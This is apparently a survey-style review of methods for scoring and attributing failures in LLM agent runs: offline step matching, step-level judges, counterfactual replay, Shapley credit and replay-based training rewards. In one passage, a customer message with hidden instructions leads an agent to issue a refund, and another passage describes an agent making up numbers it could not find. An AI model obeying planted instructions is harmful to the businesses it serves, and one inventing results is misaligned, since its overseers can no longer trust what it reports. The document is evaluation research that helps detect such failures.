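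Qu and colleagues offer another explanation, based on 512 attempts at each of 3,438 recorded steps. Reasoning made the models choose from a wider range of actions. It helped on steps they usually got wrong, but made them less consistent on steps they usually got right. When they reasoned, the models matched fewer recorded actions with one attempt per step, but were more likely to match the recorded action at least once in eight attempts. A live agent can often try something else after a poor choice, so this variety may help it in a way that testing one offline attempt per step doesn't measure.

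### Short budgets and several valid actions

Wang and colleagues found a clear positive relation between step match and live success. Their offline test, AgentNetBench, has 100 desktop tasks, and annotators listed several acceptable actions for each step so that agents lose fewer marks for valid alternatives. The live test, OSWorld-Verified, also uses desktop tasks and was run with a limit of 15 steps. Five of the agents have scores on both tests, and the table also includes their live results with a limit of 100 steps.

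| Agent | Offline step match | Live, 15 steps | Live, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 64.8% | 3.0% | 3.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 67.0% | 4.4% | 5.0% |
| OpenAI CUA | 73.1% | 26.0% | 31.4% |
| OpenCUA-7B | 75.2% | 24.3% | 26.6% |
| OpenCUA-32B | 79.1% | 29.7% | 34.8% |

The offline test ranks agents in the same order as the live test, except for OpenAI CUA and OpenCUA-7B. Wang and colleagues trained the OpenCUA agents on recordings from the same collection as the offline test, which they acknowledge raises those agents' offline scores.

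Small differences in step match also go with large differences in live success. OpenAI CUA's step match is six points higher than Qwen2.5-VL-72B's, and its live success rate is almost 22 points higher. So the offline score can help to rank these agents, but an agent that scores 67% offline can still fail 19 out of 20 live tasks.

Wang and colleagues expected the two scores to agree when the step limit is low, because an offline test measures only the agent's first choice and a low limit leaves few steps to correct it. Suppose a task needs 12 steps, and each wrong tap adds two more, one for the tap and one to go back. The agent can then make one wrong tap and still finish within a limit of 15 steps, or 19 within a limit of 50. A low limit therefore makes a live test more like an offline one, in which each wrong choice permanently lowers the score. This favours the step-wise assumption, because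 one of the main things the assumption leaves out is the agent's ability to recover from mistakes.

However, for these five agents, the correlation between step match and live success barely changed with the step limit. It was 0.96 with 15 steps and 0.95 with 100, probably because the agents seldom used the extra steps well. Wang and colleagues observe that most of the tasks need fewer than 50 actions, and that current agents are poor at noticing their mistakes and often waste extra steps in loops. Step match might predict live success less well for an agent that is good at recovering from its mistakes.

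Crediting several valid actions could matter more than the short budget, because it directly reduces one of the two errors in the GUI-Libra bound. Rescoring the same agents with only one accepted action per step would show how much it contributes. All the agents in these comparisons are much weaker than the best agents of late 2026, which may recover from mistakes more often.

### Reading steps separately and judging them together

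An evaluator can also look at steps one at a time without adding up scores for them. *Automated Trajectory Evaluation for Mobile Agents via Step-Level Consequence Reasoning and Aggregation* (Yang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) does this with CRATE, a method for judging whether a phone agent completed its task in a live run.

In the first stage, a model that can read images reviews each step separately. Given the task, the screen before the action and the action itself, it writes a short note on any relevant details and the action's likely effect, but doesn't score the step. In the second stage, the model reads all the notes in order, along with the task and the final screenshot. It lists the task's conditions and checks each one against this evidence. If any condition is unmet or unclear, the model marks the run as failed.

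In one example, an agent had to open two articles but opened only one. Each action could look reasonable on its own, and a judge can detect the mistake only by counting the articles opened across the whole run. CRATE detected it, but an earlier automatic judge passed the run.

CRATE still assumes that an evaluator can examine each step from that step's inputs alone, at least well enough to describe it. It drops the assumption that a fixed rule can combine separate step scores into a verdict, because its second stage can relate any step to any other. It also doesn't need to assume that a score measures what a step contributed, because it doesn't score steps.

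Yang, Gao and colleagues tested the design on 62 runs from a real phone, 24 of which had succeeded. The table shows the verdicts of one model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, when given different evidence.

| Evidence for the verdict | Successes recognised | Failures wrongly passed | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step notes and final screenshot | 22 of 24 | 8 of 38 | 52 of 62 |
| All screenshots and actions at once | 24 of 24 | 26 of 38 | 36 of 62 |
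| Final screenshot only | 15 of 24 | 2 of 38 | 51 of 62 |

When the model was shown everything at once, it passed most of the failed runs, and separate notes helped greatly. But with GPT-4o as the judge, the notes improved the total only from 49 to 50 runs. The benefit therefore seems to come mainly from not showing a weaker model a long series of images, and it is not evidence that the steps are independent.

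With only the final screenshot, the judge gave almost as many correct verdicts as with the full method. With the notes, it recognised seven more successes but also passed six more failures. Which method is better depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. For example, if developers use the verdicts to select runs for training, passing a failure could be worse than missing a success.

Reading steps separately can also lose information before the second stage begins. Suppose an agent has to delete a duplicate contact. The model describes step 2 without access to step 6, so its note may omit a phone number that appears again there. Without that number, the judge can't determine whether the agent deleted the right entry, even though the original screenshots contain the answer.

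A safety version of CRATE also labels each step as risky or not. On 204 runs, half of them unsafe, it correctly classified 71.1% as safe or unsafe. It was much worse at finding the first unsafe step, scoring 28.8 on a scale that gives 100 points for the exact step and deducts 20 for each step away from it.

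## Replaying a run to test what a step contributed

A researcher can test whether a step mattered by restoring the run to the moment before it, changing the step, and seeing how often the agent succeeds from there. In the date-parsing run, a test of step 6, where the agent ran a test that failed, would go as follows:

1. Restore the code and the agent's history to their state after step 5.
2. Replace the test run with another action, such as submitting the edit untested.
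3. Let the agent continue to the end, and record whether it succeeds.
4. Repeat this several times, because the agent may act differently each time.
5. Do the same with the original action in place, as a control.

The difference between the two success rates is the causal effect of the replacement. The control is needed because an agent may succeed on a second try no matter what went wrong the first time.

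Researchers can also redraw the action by letting the agent choose again from the same point. If the environment always responds in the same way, the success rate after redrawing is vₜ₋₁ and the control's is vₜ. Subtracting the control's rate from the redrawn rate gives the value increment from earlier with its sign reversed.

*Causal Agent Replay* lists three further changes: altering what the environment returned, editing the history, and switching to another model from that step onwards. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues made the first of these changes when they deleted a passage from an agent's search results.

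Liu and Li's survey *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) ranks replay as the strongest of three kinds of evidence about a step's contribution. The weakest is a sign of progress, such as a completed subgoal. Tracing which information later steps used gives stronger evidence, but it doesn't show whether the outcome would have been different without that information.

### What replay requires

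Replaying a run requires restoring the environment to an earlier state. Some actions can't be undone, such as a refund that has reached a customer's bank, so *Causal Agent Replay* uses imitation tools. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, re-execute every earlier action in a simulated business and check that each response matches the original byte for byte. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Rollout Replay*, ran the accepted fix for each coding task three times and discarded tasks whose tests gave inconsistent results. This removed 6.8% of the tasks in one collection and 9.4% in another.

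The record has to contain everything the agent could see. Some agent software drops or shortens old history when the model's context window fills up, and a researcher can't restore the prefix without recovering what the model saw. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026) also recommends recording the model version, the hardware, any outside data the agent read and the source of each random choice. Developers can record that source without added overhead if they plan for it, but they can't reconstruct it afterwards.

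A model can give different answers to the same request even with random sampling turned off. Mahale cites an experiment by Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, in which 1,000 identical requests with this setting produced 80 different answers because the model's calculations varied slightly with the load on the server. A replay can therefore diverge from the original run even when nobody has changed anything, which is another reason to run a control.

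Redrawing a step is also informative only if the agent might act differently the second time. The earlier agent always tested its edits, so redrawing that step would have no effect, however essential the testing was. To check for this, He and colleagues let the agent choose several times from the same point. If it always picks the same tool and target, they substitute a different action and execute it instead of inventing a result. The test then involves an action this agent would not normally take, so the substitute should at least be plausible.

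### Failures that need two bad steps

Suppose a support agent wrongly pays a refund because it misread the policy at one step and skipped an approval check at another. Doing either step correctly would have prevented the payment. When the agent redoes these steps, it repeats each mistake 30% of the time.

| Misread policy | Skipped check | Chance of a wrong refund |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | Kept | 100% |
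| Redrawn | Kept | 30% |
| Kept | Redrawn | 30% |
| Redrawn | Redrawn | 9% |

If the researcher redraws one step and keeps the mistake in the other, the chance of failure drops from 100% to 30%. Each mistake seems to account for 70 percentage points, or 140 together, although redrawing both steps removes only 91. If the researcher instead redraws the other step in every replay, keeping one mistake raises the chance of failure from 9% to 30%, so each accounts for only 21 points, or 42 together.

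These totals move further apart the less often the agent repeats the mistakes on a second try. If it almost never repeated them, the effects would sum to nearly 2 (200 points) with the other mistake kept and nearly 0 with it redrawn, the totals *Causal Agent Replay* gives.

The Shapley value averages the two cases, so each mistake gets (70 + 21)/2 = 45.5 points, and the two add up to the correct total of 91. In a simulated failure with these probabilities, *Causal Agent Replay* estimated 0.44 and 0.45 for the two bad steps and about zero for a third, irrelevant step. This checks the calculation against a known answer, but not on a real agent.

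An equal split is fair, but a developer may learn more from the 70-point effects. They show that repairing either step alone would prevent most of these refunds, which isn't obvious from two scores of 45.5.

### A chain with one decisive step

Replay can also give credit to a step that did nothing. Mahale shows this with a simulated run of four steps, each producing a 0 or a 1.

- Steps 1 and 3 are coin flips that have no influence on anything.
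- Step 2 retrieves a piece of information, which is also a coin flip.
- Step 4 acts on that information. It copies the value from step 2 with probability 0.9 and takes the opposite value otherwise.

The outcome is y = 0.5x₂ + 0.5x₄, where x₂ and x₄ are the values from steps 2 and 4. In the original run both were 1, so y was 1. The table shows how much the average outcome changes when a researcher redraws each step.

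| Redrawn step | Later steps drawn afresh | Later randomness held fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no influence) | −0.50 | 0 |
| 2 (retrieval) | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| 3 (no influence) | −0.05 | 0 |
| 4 (action) | −0.05 | −0.05 |

When the researcher redraws step 1 and regenerates the rest of the run, step 2 gets a new coin flip too. Its value is now 0 half the time, step 4 usually matches it, and the average outcome falls to 0.5. Redrawing step 2 has the same effect. Mahale proves that the two effects are equal in every run of this chain, so sampling more continuations wouldn't help distinguish step 1, which is irrelevant, from step 2, which is decisive.

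We can solve this problem by adding a control that replays the original action at step 1 and then continues the run. Step 2 gets a new coin flip in the control too, so the average outcome is 0.5 in both arms and the estimated effect of step 1 is correctly zero. The table shows −0.50 only because it compares each replay with the single original run.

Mahale solves this by reusing the original randomness in the steps after the changed one. Redrawing step 1 then leaves the outcome unchanged, because step 2's coin lands as it did before and step 4 copies it. Redrawing step 2 changes its value to 0 half the time, and in those cases step 4 copies the 0 and the outcome falls from 1 to 0.

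*Causal Agent Replay* instead handles the problem by choosing the latest step whose effect is clearly different from zero. In its main example, a customer's message contains hidden instructions to issue a refund. The agent decides to obey at one step and issues the refund at the next. By then the decision is already in its history, so redrawing the refund step changes little, and the rule selects the decision step.

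On Mahale's chain, this rule selected step 4 in all 60 simulated runs. With the randomness held fixed, step 2 had the largest effect in 52 of them. Mahale considers neither answer wrong, because the rule finds where the outcome became settled and the other method finds which action made the difference. Benchmarks that label the failure step disagree in a similar way about the rescue step and the point of no return.

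The step the rule selects can also depend on the number of continuations. In the run above, step 4 has an effect of only −0.05. That would usually be too small to detect with 20 continuations, so the rule would probably select step 2 instead.

### Direct and mediated effects

Holding the randomness fixed has a weakness too, because it can hide a decisive step's effect. In about one run in ten, step 4 takes the opposite value to step 2. Suppose step 2 produced 1 and step 4 produced 0, so the outcome was 0.5. If the researcher changes step 2 to 0 and reuses the same randomness, step 4 produces 1. The outcome is still 0.5, so the measured effect of step 2, the decisive step, is exactly zero.

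Splitting the total effect into a direct effect and a mediated effect explains this zero. The direct effect is the change in the outcome when a step changes but every later action stays the same. The mediated effect is the rest, which comes from how the step changes later actions. These are the effects of redrawing step 2 when it originally produced 1.

| What step 4 did in the original run | Total effect | Direct effect | Mediated effect |
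|---|---|---|---|
| Copied step 2 | −0.50 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Did the opposite | 0 | −0.25 | +0.25 |

Something similar could happen in a real system. Mahale gives the example of a retrieved document that supports approving an application but also causes a later check to raise a flag. A developer who saw only the total might conclude that the retrieval didn't matter.

The total effect is exactly zero only when the two routes have equal weight. Mahale tried five other weightings, and none gave an exact zero. But the total can be small whenever the routes oppose each other, and dividing the mediated effect by the total can then give a meaningless result. In one variant of the chain, the direct effect is −0.10 and the mediated effect is +0.40, so the total is +0.30 and the "share" that passes through later steps is 133%.

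Direct effects are also hard to interpret for agents. In the original chain, if step 2 changes while step 4 keeps its old value, step 4 has a value it would take only 10% of the time. For a coding agent, the equivalent might be changing which file it opened and then forcing it to make the same edit, perhaps to a function it has never seen.

Reusing a language model's randomness is also difficult once its history has changed. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token and uses a random number to choose one. If the probabilities change slightly, the same random number can lead to a different token. Mahale simulated this with pairs of distributions that overlapped by 82%. With 100,000 possible tokens, reusing the random number gave the same token as little as 0.4% of the time. A method that uses both sets of probabilities gave the same token 82% of the time, the highest rate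 possible, but it needs an extra model calculation at each step. Mahale has not yet tried this method on a real language model.

### Scoring a diagnosis by its repair

Canale and Soulis use replay to test how well language models diagnose failed runs. Small models worked as agents in the simulated back office of an online shop, where they paid compensation for late deliveries and handled product recalls. Another model then read each failed run, chose one step and proposed a replacement action. The original agent continued the run from that step five times after the replacement and five times after its own action. The score, called causal repair, is the difference between the two success rates.

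The software deletes free-text explanations from the replacement and shortens other text, so the replacement can't include advice to the agent and any gain has to come from the action and its result. This avoids a problem with the Graphectory experiment, where the agent received a diagnostic message as well as a chance to try again.

For each of the 62 failures, the agent had also failed the same task in at least two of three fresh attempts and had succeeded in at most one of five replays from its first irreversible action. Even so, replaying the agent's own action at a random step led to success 27.7% of the time. Without a control, a diagnosis that changed nothing would have appeared to repair more than a quarter of the failures.

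The best of 13 models, Grok 4.7, had a causal repair of 51.3 points, and the weakest had 32.3. No difference between models was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. There were five failures that no model repaired, perhaps because some runs contained several independent mistakes.

In one failed run, the agent paid a customer compensation but left required information out of the email. The models proposed quite different repairs.

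| Replacement | Success with replacement | Success with original action | Causal repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send a better email at step 43 | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | +80 |
| Look up an order at step 34 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +60 |
| Look up a different order at step 34 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +20 |
| Change a refund at step 42 | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 | −60 |

Five continuations are too few to settle most of these cases individually. Even the 60-point differences are not statistically significant (p = 0.17 by Fisher's exact test), and the 80-point difference is barely significant. The benchmark is much more informative about averages over all 62 failures.

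A repair can succeed at a step other than the one where the trouble began. Canale and Soulis describe an agent that fails to read the refund policy at step 5 and pays the wrong amount at step 40. Either making it read the policy or correcting the payment could save the run. As in the database example, which step matters more depends on what the developer wants to fix.

Agreement with labels also predicted repair poorly. When Canale and Soulis treated the step that most other models chose as the correct label, GPT-6 Astra ranked first of the 13 models, but it ranked eighth by causal repair. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.43. They also cite an analysis of earlier benchmarks in which always naming the last step matched the label 67% to 96% of the time. When they forced GPT-6.1 Sol to change the last step of every run, its causal repair fell from 45.2 to 28.1 points.

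In a second test, models monitored a run as it unfolded and could replace one irreversible action before it took effect. They weren't told whether the run would fail. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 30.6 points on the same 62 failures, 14.5 fewer than when it diagnosed them afterwards. It tended to intervene early and make the agent read something, so the agent could still repeat its mistake later. The other three models that did both tests showed no clear difference, so the drop may be specific to GPT-6.1 Sol. A developer choosing a model to supervise agents still has reason to test it on live runs.

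### Turning replays into training rewards

Li, Wang and colleagues use replay to give a coding agent rewards for individual steps during training. The agent first completes a run. The software then picks up to four steps where the agent was uncertain, with a preference for edits and shell commands, and restores the state before each one. The agent takes a different action there and continues to the end. The original step receives

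reward = R(original run) − R(alternative run),

where R is 1 if the hidden tests pass and 0 if they fail. All the other steps receive the usual reward, which is the run's result minus the average result of eight attempts at the same task.

In one example, the agent fixed most of a validation bug but made a typo in an error message, and a test failed. An alternative edit without the typo led to a pass, so the original edit received a score of 0 − 1 = −1.

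One pair of runs is weak evidence about one step, as Li, Wang and colleagues acknowledge. If the original action and the alternative each lead to success half the time, the two results will differ in half of all pairs, so the step will receive +1 or −1 half the time even though the choice made no difference. Training can tolerate this because it averages over many pairs, up to 96,000 in the main experiment.

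The researchers trained the same 14-billion-parameter model in several ways and tested each version on SWE-bench Verified. Each method in the table used 24,000 original runs. Computing time is in hours on an H100, a chip widely used for AI training.

| Training method | Tasks solved | H100-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards for outcomes only | 36.4% | 188 |
| SWE-TRACE's rubric | 39.1% | 233 |
| Replay | 41.7% | 321 |

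Replay took 71% more computing time than training on outcomes alone. Outcome-only training reached only 36.7% when it ran for as long as replay, so the extra computing time doesn't explain the gain. Combining replay with the rubric raised the result to 44.9%.

Another experiment tested whether replay helped simply by finding more successful runs to learn from. Each method had 48 H100-hours. Agents trained only on outcomes solved 33.3% of tasks. Replacing an original run with an alternative whenever the alternative did better raised this to 34.4%. Keeping the original run and using the alternative only to score the original's steps raised it to 36.2%, which suggests that comparing the two runs gives useful information about individual steps.

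The advantage depends on replays using little of the budget. When the researchers counted restoring and replaying at twice the usual rate against the same budget, the agent solved 34.8% of tasks. At four times the usual rate, it solved 33.2%, no better than with outcome-only training. Each figure comes from one training run, so the exact point where the advantage disappears is uncertain.

In *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, Li, Lee and Bareinboim (2026) also turn hypothetical changes into rewards, but try to separate skill from luck. In their example, an agent's first action leads to one of two branches. The agent's last action decides whether it gets the reward on one branch, but a coin toss decides on the other, so there the last action should receive no credit even if the agent wins. They replace different sets of actions, keep the original run's random outcomes wherever the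 situation still matches, and compute Shapley values from the results. In small test environments, an agent trained on these values learned faster than agents trained with existing methods.

This would be harder with a language-model agent. Its situation includes its whole history, so after one action is changed, its situation never exactly matches the original run again. The method would then resample everything after that action, and irrelevant steps could receive credit, as step 1 did in Mahale's chain.

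### How many continuations a test needs

A standard formula gives the approximate number of continuations needed in each arm, meaning with the change and with the original action:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²,

where p and q are the two true success rates. The value 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the effect. For success rates of 45% and 55%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.495 / 0.01, or about 390.

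| Difference in success rate, centred on 50% | Continuations per arm |
|---|---|
| 40 points | 21 |
| 20 points | 94 |
| 10 points | 390 |
| 5 points | 1,560 |

Detecting an effect half as large takes roughly four times as many continuations. Most of the increments in the date-parsing example were between 5 and 20 points, so measuring them would take many continuations. But skipping the test at step 6 lowered the chance of success from 70% to 10%, and about a dozen continuations per arm would usually be enough to detect that.

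Testing a replacement for each of the eight steps would take roughly 6,000 continuations to detect 10-point effects, close to the 6,258 in the entire ReplayRCA study. Redrawing the steps would take about half as many, because the control for one step also serves as the redraw for the next. In both the control and the redraw, the agent keeps the original action at the earlier step and chooses the next one afresh.

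He et al. ran 1,901 continuations in 12.7 hours on the simpler task of finding the right files, and still couldn't reliably locate the decisive steps. At that speed, testing a replacement for every step of a 50-step run would take about 11 days. At a 5% significance level, two or three of the 50 steps would appear to matter by chance, and correcting for this would require even more continuations.

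Replay tests need fewer continuations when success is rare, because results vary less. Detecting a rise in the success rate from 5% to 15% takes about 140 continuations per arm. This makes replay more practical for failures that persist across reruns, like those in ReplayRCA. Developers can also use a method that needs less compute to pick out a few suspicious steps, then replay only those.

Developers can also spread the continuations over many runs. To find out whether skipping tests harms an agent, a developer could take 390 runs in which it skipped one and replay each run once with the test and once without. This takes no more compute than replaying a single run 780 times, and it gives an average effect that should apply more widely, but it doesn't show whether the skipped test caused any particular failure.

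## Judges that score steps by reading the record

An LLM judge is much cheaper than replay because it reads the record of a run instead of running the agent again. Developers have to choose how much of the record to show the judge, and that choice limits what its scores can mean.

| What the judge reads | What it can assess | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| One step alone | Faults visible in the step itself, such as a badly formed command | It can't tell whether the step made sense at that point |
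| The prefix and the step | Local correctness, and the agent's chance of success from there | It can't tell whether the agent later repaired a mistake |
| The whole run and its outcome | Which step was probably the decisive error, and which information proved relevant | Hindsight can make a reasonable step look like a mistake |

None of these judges measures a causal effect. The record doesn't show what would have happened after a different action, so a judge has to estimate it.

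Reading one step at a time works well for faults that are visible in the step itself. In *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents*, Madvil, Dym and colleagues (2026) tested a product of their own company, Deepchecks. The product judges each model call or tool call separately, sometimes with a little context from neighbouring calls. They used TRAIL, a set of 148 runs in which annotators had marked 841 errors. Of the calls the product flagged, 82% in research tasks and 86% in coding tasks contained a marked error. When the same model, GPT-5.4, read each run whole, the figures were 29% and 7%. This measure doesn't count the errors a judge misses, so a judge can score well by flagging only obvious ones.

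Some faults only appear across several steps. In one run, an agent had to find two numbers in a YouTube video and eventually made them up. Judging each step separately caught the invented numbers and a badly formed tool call, but missed that the agent had retrieved nothing useful and kept repeating a failing approach. Judging the run as a whole caught both faults but missed the badly formed call, so Madvil and colleagues use both methods.

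By default, their system fails the whole run if any step fails, even if the agent later repairs the mistake. The minimum rule has the same weakness.

### Finding the decisive error in Who&When

Who&When (Zhang et al., 2025) is the usual test of whether a judge can find the decisive error. It contains 184 failed runs by 127 systems of cooperating agents. In 126 of the runs, an algorithm had assembled the team of agents, and these runs have at most ten steps. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, a hand-designed system, and have up to 130 steps.

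Three experts spent about 84 hours in total labelling the responsible agent and the decisive step. Each was unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels, and they settled these by discussion. The labels are therefore expert opinions about what a correction would have achieved, and nobody checked them by replaying the runs.

GPT-4o judged the runs in three ways. One judge read the whole run at once. Another read the run in order and stopped at the first step it considered a mistake. The third decided which half of the run contained the mistake, then repeated this on smaller and smaller parts. The table shows how often each judge picked exactly the labelled step, both when it was given the correct answer to the agents' task and when it wasn't.

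| Judge | Short runs, answer shown | Short runs, no answer | Hand-crafted system, answer shown | Hand-crafted system, no answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 19.1% | 19.1% | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Whole run at once | 12.5% | 13.5% | 5.3% | 3.5% |
| Step by step | 25.5% | 15.3% | 7.0% | 8.8% |
| Repeated halving | 24.0% | 16.6% | 6.9% | 6.9% |

The 14.2% accuracy often quoted from this study is the average of the four step-by-step results. Random choice would average 11.6%. The best result for the hand-crafted system in this table, 8.77%, amounts to about five runs. Later tests in the same paper did slightly better on this system's runs. Accuracy reached 12.3% when the whole-run judge chose the agent and the step-by-step judge chose among that agent's steps, and 13.8% when a step-by-step judge used OpenAI's o1.

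The whole-run judge was better at roughly locating the mistake. It named the right agent 53.5% of the time on average, compared with 32% for the step-by-step judge. On the hand-crafted system, it came within five steps of the labeled step in 43% of runs, compared with 34% for the step-by-step judge. The step-by-step judge also stops at the first mistake it finds, which is the wrong rule for this benchmark because the agents may have corrected that mistake later.

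### What newer methods add

By October 2026, accuracy had risen to 50.0% on the short runs and 33.3% on the hand-crafted system.

| Method | Short runs | Hand-crafted system |
|---|---|---|
| Step by step, GPT-4o, no answer shown (2025) | 15.3% | 8.8% |
| Step by step, GPT-5.6 Luna | 32.0% | 19.0% |
| Tracing how errors spread | 50.0% | 32.8% |
| *ReCast* | 45.4% | 33.3% |

In *ReCast*'s tests, a newer model roughly doubled the accuracy of the step-by-step judge. The last two methods are about equal on the hand-crafted system, where they differ by less than one run.

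The third row comes from Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*. They used GPT-4o and didn't show it the correct answer, so their gain over the first row comes mainly from the method. It works as follows:

1. Find the step where the failure becomes visible, such as a wrong final answer.
2. Build a graph showing which steps used information from which earlier ones.
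3. Trace back through the graph from the visible failure, then go forward again and mark where each error entered, spread or was corrected.
4. Separately, look for loops in which the agents keep trying the same thing without progress.
5. Pick up to four candidate steps and judge which repair would have saved the run.

When GPT-4o chose the candidates directly, with the last stage unchanged, accuracy fell to 29.4% on the short runs and 19.0% on the hand-crafted system. Dropping only the search for loops reduced accuracy on the short runs to 33.3%, but on the hand-crafted system the method got just one fewer run right.

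Some of the improvement may come from matching the annotators' habits, because the method includes rules for dividing responsibility, for example between the agent that wrote a plan and the one that carried it out. Three newer models did worse than GPT-4o with this method, at about 40% on the short runs, so its instructions may suit GPT-4o in particular. The last stage relies on the model's opinion of each repair, and the labels rely on the experts' opinions, so a high score shows that the model and the experts agree about what would have happened. The repair might still fail in a replay.

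Knowing which steps share information isn't enough to assign blame. *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) gives an example in which a program correctly identified Braintree and Honolulu as the two US presidents' birthplaces furthest apart. The next agent misread this as Honolulu and Quincy, and a later agent repeated the error in the final answer. A graph of shared information would connect all three steps, but only the second introduced the mistake.

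Their method therefore checks how a step used its source and whether the step introduced, passed on or repaired an error. In tests on four sets of runs, adding the graph alone gave mixed results, and adding these checks as well raised accuracy by a further 2.4 to 3.4 percentage points. On three of the sets, checking only the most likely connections worked at least as well as checking every pair of steps, with 13% to 23% as many checks.

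*DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also combines a graph with imagined repairs, and it extends the definition of the decisive error to failures with several causes. If no single correction would save the run, it selects the one that would reduce the failure most. To test a step, it corrects the run up to that point and attaches the original later steps. This can mislead, because an agent that had found the right file at step 2 would probably not have taken the same later steps.

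*ReCast* trains a small network to rank the steps in a run by how likely they are to be the decisive error. The network's input is the numbers a language model computes internally while reading each step, rather than a verdict from the model. The network normally compares all the steps in a run. Replacing it with one that handles each step separately lowered accuracy across all of Who&When only from 41.6% to 40.5%. The internal numbers for each step already reflect the run up to that step, so the small drop suggests that also using later steps added little for this method.

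### Planted errors and natural ones

The scores are far higher on Who&When Pro, a later benchmark of runs with deliberately inserted errors. *ReCast* found the right step 91.4% of the time on that benchmark, compared with 35.7% and 27.0% on two sets of runs from TraceElephant, where the failures occurred naturally.

*RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows the same gap with a much simpler method. It scores each step using only the step's words, fragments of those words, and their overlap with the task description. After training on labelled failures, the method found the planted error 90.9% of the time in Who&When Pro, but found the decisive error only 27.1% of the time in TraceElephant.

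Planted errors are thus often recognisable from the text of a single step, perhaps partly because inserting them leaves traces in the wording. Natural errors are harder to find this way, as we would expect if their importance depends on the rest of the run. But differences in dataset size and run length also contribute to the gap. Who&When Pro had 6,257 runs for training and testing, with about six steps each, while TraceElephant had 218 runs with about 27 steps each. Fewer examples and more steps to choose from would lower accuracy even if the errors were equally recognisable.

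Once the faulty step is known, the type of error can sometimes be classified more accurately from that step's text than from the whole run. Duan and colleagues held the choice of agent and step fixed, and got the agent, step and error type all right in 77.5% of runs when they classified the error from the step, compared with 69.3% when they used the whole run. The full record also contains the consequences of the error, which can look like errors of other kinds.

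### The file-localisation study

These benchmarks test judges against human labels or planted errors. In August 2026, He and colleagues instead tried to use replay to measure what steps contributed, and tested how a judge's choice depends on the information it is given. They used a simple coding task in which the agent reads a bug report and names the files that need changing, without editing them. The agent, Codex CLI with GPT-5.5, completed 499 runs on problems from 12 repositories in SWE-bench Verified. In 94% of the runs, it named every file in the accepted fix.

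The agent's steps depended heavily on what earlier steps had returned. When the agent moved to something it had not visited before, a predictor that read only the latest tool output had the right target among its top three guesses 33% of the time, compared with 6% for a predictor based on how the program's files depend on each other. A judge that sees a step without the output that prompted it therefore lacks much of the explanation for that step.

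For the replay test, the researchers picked five evenly spaced points in each of 38 runs, let the agent continue eight times from each point, and measured the share of the correct files it found. The test used 1,901 continuations. Of the 190 estimated step effects, ten (5.3%) were significant at the 5% level, about as many as chance would produce. None remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

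The steps may still have made a difference. By the formula in the previous section, eight continuations per arm can reliably detect only differences of about 57 percentage points or more in a pass-or-fail result centred on 50%. The share of files found is a finer measure, but the agent was already doing so well that it had little room to improve. Each estimate also covers all the steps between two chosen points, so a useful step could cancel out a harmful one.

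After adjusting for average success, the task accounted for 64% of the differences in how much the continuations varied, compared with about 20% expected by chance. The step's position and the type of tool had no detectable effect. He and colleagues conclude that uncertainty about the outcome depends mainly on the task, and that more replays alone are unlikely to solve the problem.

In the judge experiment, GPT-5.5 chose the step to blame in each of 70 runs. It judged each run twice with the same instructions, once after reading the whole run and its outcome, and once after reading only the first 60% without the outcome. With the whole run, it chose a later step in 59 cases, the same step in ten and an earlier step in one. On average, the blamed step was 21% of the way through the run when GPT-5.5 read only the first part, and 75% when it read the whole run. Two other models also blamed later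 steps when they read the whole run, by 43% and 39% of the run's length, on the 23 runs that all three judged.

Some of this shift is built into the design, because the judge can choose only from the steps it is shown. A judge that chose at random would pick a step 30% of the way through on average in the shortened version and 50% in the full one, a shift of 0.20 without any bias. The measured shift is much larger, but a step near the end may sometimes be the decisive error. A cleaner test would have the judge choose from the first 60% of steps in both versions. It would also reveal the later steps and the outcome separately, since either could have changed the judge's choice. Only 19 of the 70 runs failed, so most had no decisive error to find.

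When the judge saw the whole run, 90% of the steps it chose had opened or revealed a file from the accepted fix, compared with 41% of all steps. Among such steps, it tended to choose later ones. He et al. interpret this as a judgement of each step's relevance to the task, which is useful but doesn't measure what the step caused. One of the other two models showed no clear preference for these steps.

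The researchers had also planned to compare the judge's choices with the replay results. The two picked different steps in 97% of runs, but the replay estimates were mostly noise, and two unrelated choices among about 20 steps would disagree almost as often, so the researchers withdrew this test. Without reliable causal results for comparison, they couldn't measure how often the judge blamed the wrong step. The study also covered only the search for files, and judges may behave differently when an agent edits code or uses other tools.

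### Why later steps can distort a causal reading

Later events can make a step appear to affect the outcome when it doesn't. Suppose an agent tosses a coin to decide whether to run an optional check that has no effect on success. Half of its tasks are easy and always succeed, and half are hard and always fail. A warning appears later in the log if the agent ran the check, if the task is hard, or both. The four cases below are equally likely.

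| Agent ran the check | Task | Warning appears | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Easy | Yes | Success |
| Yes | Hard | Yes | Failure |
| No | Easy | No | Success |
| No | Hard | Yes | Failure |

Across all runs, the agent succeeds half the time whether or not it runs the check. But among the runs with a warning, it succeeds half the time with the check and never without it. The check seems to raise the success rate by 50 percentage points, although it has no effect on success. This happens because, without the check, a warning appears only when the task is hard.

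In causal inference, a collider is a variable that two others both influence. Selecting runs by a collider's value can create a false link between its causes. An agent's later steps and the run's outcome are both colliders, because they depend on what the agent did earlier and on how hard the task is.

The prefix is safe to use if it includes everything the model saw, because the agent's next action then depends only on the prefix and on random sampling. The difficulty of the task can affect the action only through the prefix, so comparing different actions after the same prefix is like running a small randomised experiment.

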